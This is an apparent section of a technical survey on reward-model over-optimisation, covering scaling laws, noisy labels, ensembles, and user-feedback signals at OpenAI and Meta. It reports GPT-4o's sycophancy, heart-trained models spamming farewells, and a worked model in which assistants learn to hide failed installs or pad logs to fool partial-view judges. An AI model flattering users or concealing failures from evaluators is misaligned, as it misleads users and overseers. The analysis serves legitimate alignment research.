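In each formula, α reflects the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times that K. The team chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so the same K does not indicate the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

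Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a response that scores s above average is on average better by

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

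The effect of data size was less clear, and the team found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one.

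### A ceiling set by data and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed such a rule in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability p. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and if p is tiny, data hardly carry over from one prompt to another. The developers have M comparisons, between pairs they chose without knowing the rewards, and allow a divergence of at most K. The starting model ignores rewards, so its responses are worth μ on average. Let Δ be the average improvement on that. Then

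$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two short halves. The first uses only the divergence. For any quantity f, a standard inequality limits how much its average can grow when the policy moves away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{f}].$$

Let R be the true reward of the chosen response, and set f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t. Under the starting model R follows the normal distribution, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

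$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't beat someone who knows the true reward of every compared response, picks the best suitable one, and settles for μ if none is better. Call that person's gain Z. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and e^{tZ} is at most 1 plus the sum of e^{t(R−μ)} over them. Each term in that sum has the average G = exp(t²σ²/2), which is at least 1, so

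$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM \cdot G \le (1 + 2pM) \cdot G.$$

Since e^{t𝔼[Z]} is no larger than 𝔼[e^{tZ}] (Jensen's inequality), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier bound with log(1+2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the ceiling surprisingly little. Suppose σ and p are both 1 and K is large enough not to matter. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling by 37%, from about 3.8 to 5.2. Doubling the ceiling from there, to 10.3, would take more than 10²² comparisons. Extra data make more difference when comparisons carry over poorly. With p = 0.001, the same increase in data raises the ceiling from 1.3 to 3.6.

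A construction by Aouad and his co-authors compares every pair within a fixed set of responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can hold about 775 responses. The best of 775 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling is 5.2. As M and K grow, the construction comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

### Choosing the divergence

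The formula implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once K passes 13.3, and ten times as many comparisons would raise that threshold by only 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, K grows like log N, so N should increase in proportion to M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one leaves the ceiling unchanged and creates more scope for exploiting the proxy's errors.

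However, the ceiling only flattens, while Gao's curves fall. The point where they start to fall depends on the proxy's errors, which the ceiling doesn't describe. Nobody knows p for real prompts, either. The law is therefore a better guide to how K should change as the data grow than to the value of K itself.

Divergence also doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible gain in reward for a given divergence K, which is exactly σ√(2K) when rewards are normally distributed. In their tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N came close to this limit at every K, but it needed up to almost 10,000 responses per prompt. Three common training methods fell well short of the limit.

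Their analysis also explains why a proxy's errors do more damage as optimisation intensifies. Developers often subtract a penalty λK from the expected reward. The best policy under that penalty is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward. If the proxy overrates one response by 1, that response becomes e^{1/λ} times too likely relative to the others. The factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 148 when λ is 0.2.

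### What the experiment supports

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, drew 600 responses to each and paired them off, for 300 comparisons per prompt. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each M they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

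The curve a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With clean labels, it explained between 97% and 99.2% across all proxy sizes. The results were similar when best-of-N was replaced with a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning.

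A curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and the team's test could not distinguish the two because they have nearly the same shape over this range of M. The test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Because a and b were free parameters, the fit does not test whether the constant in the theorem is right.

The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Every test response in the experiment was new to the proxy, so all of the gain came from generalising between responses, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The gold scores also weren't quite normal, as the theory assumes they are. The results therefore support the shape of the formula more than the explanation for it, and no experiment has yet tested that shape with human preferences or a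 fully trained policy.

Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, because neither half of the proof depends on the labels' values, but they do reduce the gain that can be achieved with the data. In the construction with 775 responses, each response takes part in 774 comparisons, so its share of wins is a good guide to its rank even if many individual labels are wrong. As M grows, the loss from picking the wrong winner shrinks to zero. Random noise therefore lowers the constant in front of the square root but doesn't change the square-root form. In the experiment with a third of the labels flipped, the square-root curve still explained about 95% of the variation, although log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The result would no longer hold if labellers all favoured long answers, because the shares of wins would then converge to a ranking that also favours long answers.

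### How often people agree

Recent data suggest that human labels are noisy, though perhaps less so than in some of these experiments. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

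The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but that is too low if the disagreements are random slips. Suppose every pair is equally hard and each expert picks the better report with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1−q)², which equals 0.714 when q is about 0.83. A model that always picked the better report would match one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. Accuracy at matching a single expert is capped at 71.4% only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which experts are evenly split.

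In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.68 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The team had left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and were unanimous on 39% of the samples, compared with 6% for random guessing.

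People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 repeats, the overall rate could easily be off by ten points. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes.

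### Pessimism and ensembles

If the proxy's errors are worst on unusual responses, one remedy is to trust its scores less there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y).$$

The uncertainty u is estimated from the error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This error is small on familiar responses and large on strange ones. The test problems had known answers, so no gold model was needed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each rule was used to choose from 512 candidates.

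| Rule for choosing | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On school maths, the score with the reward model alone reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of candidates grew. The penalty prevented most of that fall. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, which helps when the starting model usually gives sensible answers and the reward model is poor.

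Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, and all score another 2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2, although four of the five models score the second higher. The second response ranks higher under the minimum, 2 to 1, and under the variance rule with a multiple of 0.5, 2 to −0.7.

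In best-of-N tests with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the gold model's labels were flipped, whereas the mean did over-optimise with those noisy labels. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small divergence penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which considerably reduced its performance.

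Results with human comparisons were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on general text) than when they differed only in the last stage of training. In one summarisation test, summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other kind of ensemble, which takes less compute to train, and 85.3% for a single reward model. But the members still shared some errors. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

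Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about training: as an ensemble grows, the policy settles on whatever its members prefer on average, including any bias they share.

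Disagreement between judges can't reveal a bias they all share. If every judge overrates lists by the same amount, their scores match those accurate judges would give if lists really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Caution can also backfire, as in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), where reasoning models that stayed closer to their starting point during training on fixed data exploited the reward model more when they later trained on fresh outputs.

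### A few clean labels

A small set of trustworthy labels can supply that outside evidence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use one to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. Their labels mark single responses as good or bad. For a given response, let a be the probability that a good one gets a bad label, and b the probability that a bad one gets a good label. If the observed label is good, the method replaces the usual training loss with

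$$\frac{(1-b)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - a\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-a-b},$$

where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the losses for the two possible labels. A bad label gets the mirror-image formula. If a and b are both 0.2, a good label contributes 1.33 ℓ_good − 0.33 ℓ_bad. A truly good response gets that loss 80% of the time and 1.33 ℓ_bad − 0.33 ℓ_good the other 20%, and the average is exactly ℓ_good. The correction thus cancels the noise on average, provided a and b are right.

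Noisy labels alone don't determine a and b, so the team held back 5% of the training data with clean labels. A second network predicts a and b for each response, and is trained to make the pairs of responses and corrected labels resemble the clean set as closely as possible.

On three public datasets, Pan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average label.

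| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

With one error rate for all responses, the HelpSteer figure fell to 0.100, so estimating the rates separately accounted for a little under half of the gain over no correction on that dataset. Several rivals had a smaller average absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer, but CleanRM's reward model produced the safest policies. On one safety test, a language model trained with it scored 0.794, compared with 0.749 for the best rival and 0.665 without correction.

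Pan and colleagues made the noise in these tests artificially, by flipping labels at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ratings. If the people who supply the clean set share a bias with everyone else, that bias will count as correct in the method. The method also doesn't yet handle comparisons. The team chose single-response labels because products can collect them as clicks and likes, without asking users to read two answers.

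## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as training signals in ChatGPT and Meta AI

A popular chatbot collects ratings at almost no cost, because some users tap a thumbs-up or a heart next to an answer. OpenAI and Meta have both trained language models on these reactions. Unlike trained annotators' labels, they come from the people the product is for. But few users leave them, and a reaction shows that an answer pleased someone but not why.

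### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a pattern known as *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

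*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

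Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4. Any one change leaves a net penalty of 0.6 points, but all three together give flattery a net reward of 0.2, so training starts to produce more of it.

In its "early assessment", OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account includes no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus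 on short-term feedback.

In OpenAI's review before launch, offline tests generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which compares a small random group of users given the new version with everyone else, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favorable test results and the testers' impressions, and it later called its decision to launch the model wrong.

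The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the test.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

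Users of other chatbots also seem to reward agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was Claude sycophantically validating what the user already thought. In a set of user-rated conversations, those with potential for distortion received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These conversations may not have caused harm, and users who rate may differ from those who don't. But when users did adopt a distorted belief, most kept believing it and expressed no regret, so they were unlikely to give a thumbs-down.

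### Training a model to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

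The team trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. A random million responses from live traffic would contain only about a thousand hearts, so the team oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although most satisfied users never react. Given one response with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals, which rarely get hearts.

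Han and colleagues tested whether the classifier could predict a new model's effect on heart reactions. They took ten earlier models, none of them trained directly for hearts, and averaged the classifier's scores for each model's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in live A/B tests.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward and 0.3 for a safety reward.

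| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 more hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is about 97, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow because it assumes every message is independent. The test assigned users rather than individual messages to each version, and some users give far more hearts than others.

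Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heart-seeking one. Those percentages mean little, because scores from a Bradley–Terry model, such as the helpfulness model, have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores are on the usual scale, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the most heart-seeking version means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. For the middle version, the figure is about 52%.

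The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart-trained models also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. One trained model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the largest weight sometimes replied "bye" turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. The trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

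But farewells can't explain much of the 28%. Even if messages with an added "bye" received twice the usual number of hearts, adding it to another 2.1% of messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the tone. The repeated farewell is a useful warning, but removing it would leave most of the change in place. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

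### Why a correlation of 0.95 was not enough

Among models not trained for hearts, those with higher scores received more hearts. Optimising the score is justified only if that relationship survives training and hearts keep tracking what users need. The relationship largely survived in Meta's experiment, where the score rose by 33% and hearts by 28% for the version with the largest weight. But helpfulness fell as hearts rose. The correlation between score and hearts couldn't have revealed this because it didn't include helpfulness.

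The correlation is also uncertain because it covers only ten models, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.99. It compares model averages, so it is little help in identifying which individual responses the classifier overrates.

A score can be unsafe to optimise even if its correlation with the true reward is 0.95 across individual responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a good proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as the model before optimisation. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Suppose that for 99.9% of a model's responses the proxy equals the true reward, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are premature farewells, which have a proxy score of 5 but a true reward of −5. The correlation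 is still 0.95 because farewells are so rare.

The effect on the true reward depends on how hard the developers optimise the proxy. If they pick the best of four responses by the proxy, a farewell is rarely among them, and the true reward rises from 0 to about 1. With 1,000 responses, at least one farewell is present 63% of the time and almost always gets the highest proxy score, so the true reward falls to about −2.

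A general bound has the same shape. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. If optimisation raises the average proxy by a, the true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\Big)^2\right].$$

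Here π₀ is the base policy, π is the optimised policy, and √χ² is the most that moving from π₀ to π can raise the average error. With r = 0.95, the gain in the proxy must exceed 0.31 times √χ² before the bound guarantees any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method, based on a similar lower bound, that keeps the policy closer to its starting point when the correlation is weak.

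Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. This is a more modest use than training on the score. Once developers train on it, the score is no longer an independent check on the resulting model.

### Four biases in a social chatbot

Another team at Meta tried such signals on the AI characters that users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 successive versions of the model. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. They also trained models to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

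In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation closely matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. The team still judged the signal models unsuitable for direct optimisation because it had found four biases in them.

Users often give feedback late in a conversation. They seldom rate a clarifying question, but then give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The reward model therefore learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good.

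Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, and the reward model rewards these pleasantries. Nie and colleagues link this effect to ChatGPT's sycophancy. It also resembles the farewells in Han's experiment.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose these two uses have equal numbers of ratings, and 90% are positive for role-play but 60% for images. A model that only detects the use would rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. But it could not choose between two answers to the same prompt, which training requires. Some of the 85% accuracy of Han's classifier may have come from this shortcut, since hearts also cluster in certain kinds of conversation.

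Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns. If the user was already happy, the reward model predicts a good rating whatever the last response was like.

The team used only predicted continuation and thumbs-up, and only as additional scores in *rejection sampling*. This method generates several responses to each prompt from recent traffic and adds the highest-scoring one to the training data if its score passes a threshold. The signals could therefore help choose among responses from existing models, but the team never used reinforcement learning to optimize the model directly for them. Selection can still exploit a bias if it is repeated often enough. Han and colleagues chose the best of only four responses at a time, but did so over roughly 10,000 training steps.

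The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts according to the reward model for user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A reward model for internal traffic put its win rate at only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases. The live tests measure only engagement, the product's stated goal, so they can't show whether the conversations were good for users.

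### Who leaves a rating

All of these signals come from users who chose to react, and people with strong feelings are more likely to react. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, and 80% of them satisfy the user.

| Users | Conversations | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 10,000 | 4% | 400 up |
| Content | 70,000 | 0.2% | 140 up |
| Disappointed | 15,000 | 1% | 150 down |
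| Angry | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 down |

Only 540 of the 1,690 ratings are positive, so the chatbot appears to satisfy 32% of its users, which is 48 points too low. As with the large vaccine surveys, more data would not reduce this bias.

The bias varies between versions, so developers can't reliably compare them by their share of positive ratings. If a new version delights 5,000 content users by flattering them, the share of positive ratings rises from 32% to 39%, though no more users are satisfied than before. If another version makes 5,000 disappointed users content, true satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, but the share of positive ratings rises only to 33%, so a model trained to raise that share would learn to flatter.

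The size of the distortion depends on a single ratio. Let κ be how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to leave a rating than a satisfied one. Then

$$\frac{\text{satisfied}}{\text{dissatisfied}} = \kappa \times \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}.$$

In the table, κ is about 8.5. Multiplying 540/1,150 by 8.5 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the true 80%. An analyst who guessed that κ was 2.5 would get 54%, one who ignored the problem would get 32%, and the ratings fit both of these answers as well as they fit 80%.

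### Correcting for the missing ratings

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to make this correction without knowing κ exactly. The method groups conversations by topic and estimates three unknowns for each group: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The data provide only two numbers per topic, the total ratings and the positive ratings, so the share of good answers is not identifiable without further assumptions. The method supplies these as prior probabilities.

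They tested it on 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counting a score of 7 out of 10 or more as good. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic. They then simulated users whose willingness to rate varied by topic, and who were up to ten times more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

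| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive ratings | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Reweighting topics by their response rates | 37.9% | 24.6 |
| Bayesian, no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users | 36.4% | 26.1 |
| Bayesian, same two response rates for every topic | 84.7% | 22.2 |
| Bayesian, separate rates by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 32.5 |
| Bayesian, separate rates by topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 7.7 |

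Reweighting by topic helps if people rate some topics more than others, but it can't correct for unhappy users rating more within each topic. The Bayesian models with weak priors missed by 22 to 33 points. The version with informed priors assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around each figure. In 50 repeated simulations, its 95% interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide.

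The informed version's error stayed between 4 and 13 points as Morandi and Viswanathan varied the strength of the bias. At the strongest setting, the raw share was off by 43 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the raw share was off by only 2.5 points, while the informed version was off by 12.5 because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

The simulated conditions also favored the method. Satisfied users responded 7% of the time on average, which exactly matched the prior, and users rated 16.7% of all answers, far more than the 0.1% that received hearts at Meta.

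For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming that about half of all answers are good. κ is then the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. Putting this κ into the formula above gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50% satisfied, whatever the counts. They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality. Wide priors do keep the interval from being too narrow, but its centre still comes largely from the assumption. The method looks more useful for tracking later changes with the priors held fixed, provided users' rating habits don't change too.

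A small random sample would give a much better estimate of the level of satisfaction. If the chatbot's developers could learn whether the user was satisfied in 400 randomly chosen conversations, the standard error would be 2 points, and they would not need to guess κ. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their own estimates against a small labelled set.

Neither remedy would necessarily have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o. In the simulation, every rating is accurate and the only problem is which users leave one. But a user who enjoys flattery would report being satisfied even in a random sample. To find out whether the flattery helped that user, someone would have to ask a different question, or ask it later.

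## Judges who see only part of what an AI did

The users who rated GPT-4o could at least read its whole answer. When an assistant installs software, the person rating it usually sees only a log and has to guess what else the assistant did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what an assistant learns from such ratings.

In their model, the assistant's work produces a history h, the sequence of states the computer passes through. The *return* G(h) is the history's total reward by the judge's own values. The judge sees only an *observation* o, such as the log, and forms a *belief* B(h | o), which gives each possible history a probability. The return the judge expects is

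$$(BG)(o) = \sum_h B(h \mid o)\, G(h).$$

The judge compares pairs of logs by the Boltzmann choice rule, using expected returns. So the analyst knows how the judge chooses, unlike with an agent whose planner is unknown, and the judge's only limitation is missing information.

A standard reward model treats these answers as comparisons of the histories themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data the model learns the return as the judge perceives it, G_obs(h) = (BG)(o(h)), up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the policy's average G_obs, instead of J(π), its average true return.

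### What a silent log is worth

In the first example, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The attempt succeeds half the time. If it fails, the assistant can log the failure or hide it. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a success 11, a logged failure −4, and a hidden failure −5.

A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If a judge who sees that log thinks the two are equally likely, they will value it at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest failure.

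| Plan after installing the drivers | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any failure | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this judge's ratings favours hiding failures. The incentive disappears only if the judge is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched at that threshold.

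A suspicious judge creates a different problem. In the second example, the assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, again with even odds of success. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to it. The assistant can instead produce a long log that proves the success, but this reduces the outcome's value by 1 because the judge dislikes reading it. Compared with stopping after Python, a success is worth 5 more and a failure 1 less. The last two columns of the table show a trusting judge, who is 90% sure that NumPy was installed when the log shows no error, and a suspicious one, who is 10% sure.

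| Plan after installing Python | True value | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best plan is to use the default log, but neither judge's ratings lead to it, because the trusting judge rewards an assistant that skips the work and the suspicious judge rewards one that pads the log.

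### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes with two quantities, the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

$$E^+(h) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)), \qquad E^-(h) = \max(0,\, G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)).$$

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average amounts by which the judge overrates and underrates the histories that a policy π produces. Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the judge overrates it more (higher Ē⁺) and it looks better to the judge (higher J_obs). It shows *overjustification* if the judge underrates it less (lower Ē⁻) but it achieves less (lower J). Neither definition requires the assistant to have any intention.

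Their theorem covers the case where each state always produces the same observation. Take a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs, and a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. From the definitions,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

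The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. This means its Ē⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), its Ē⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. Both happen with the assistant that stops after Python. The trusting judge overrates it by 4.5, and the assistant avoids the underestimate (0.25 on average) that the default log would have caused.

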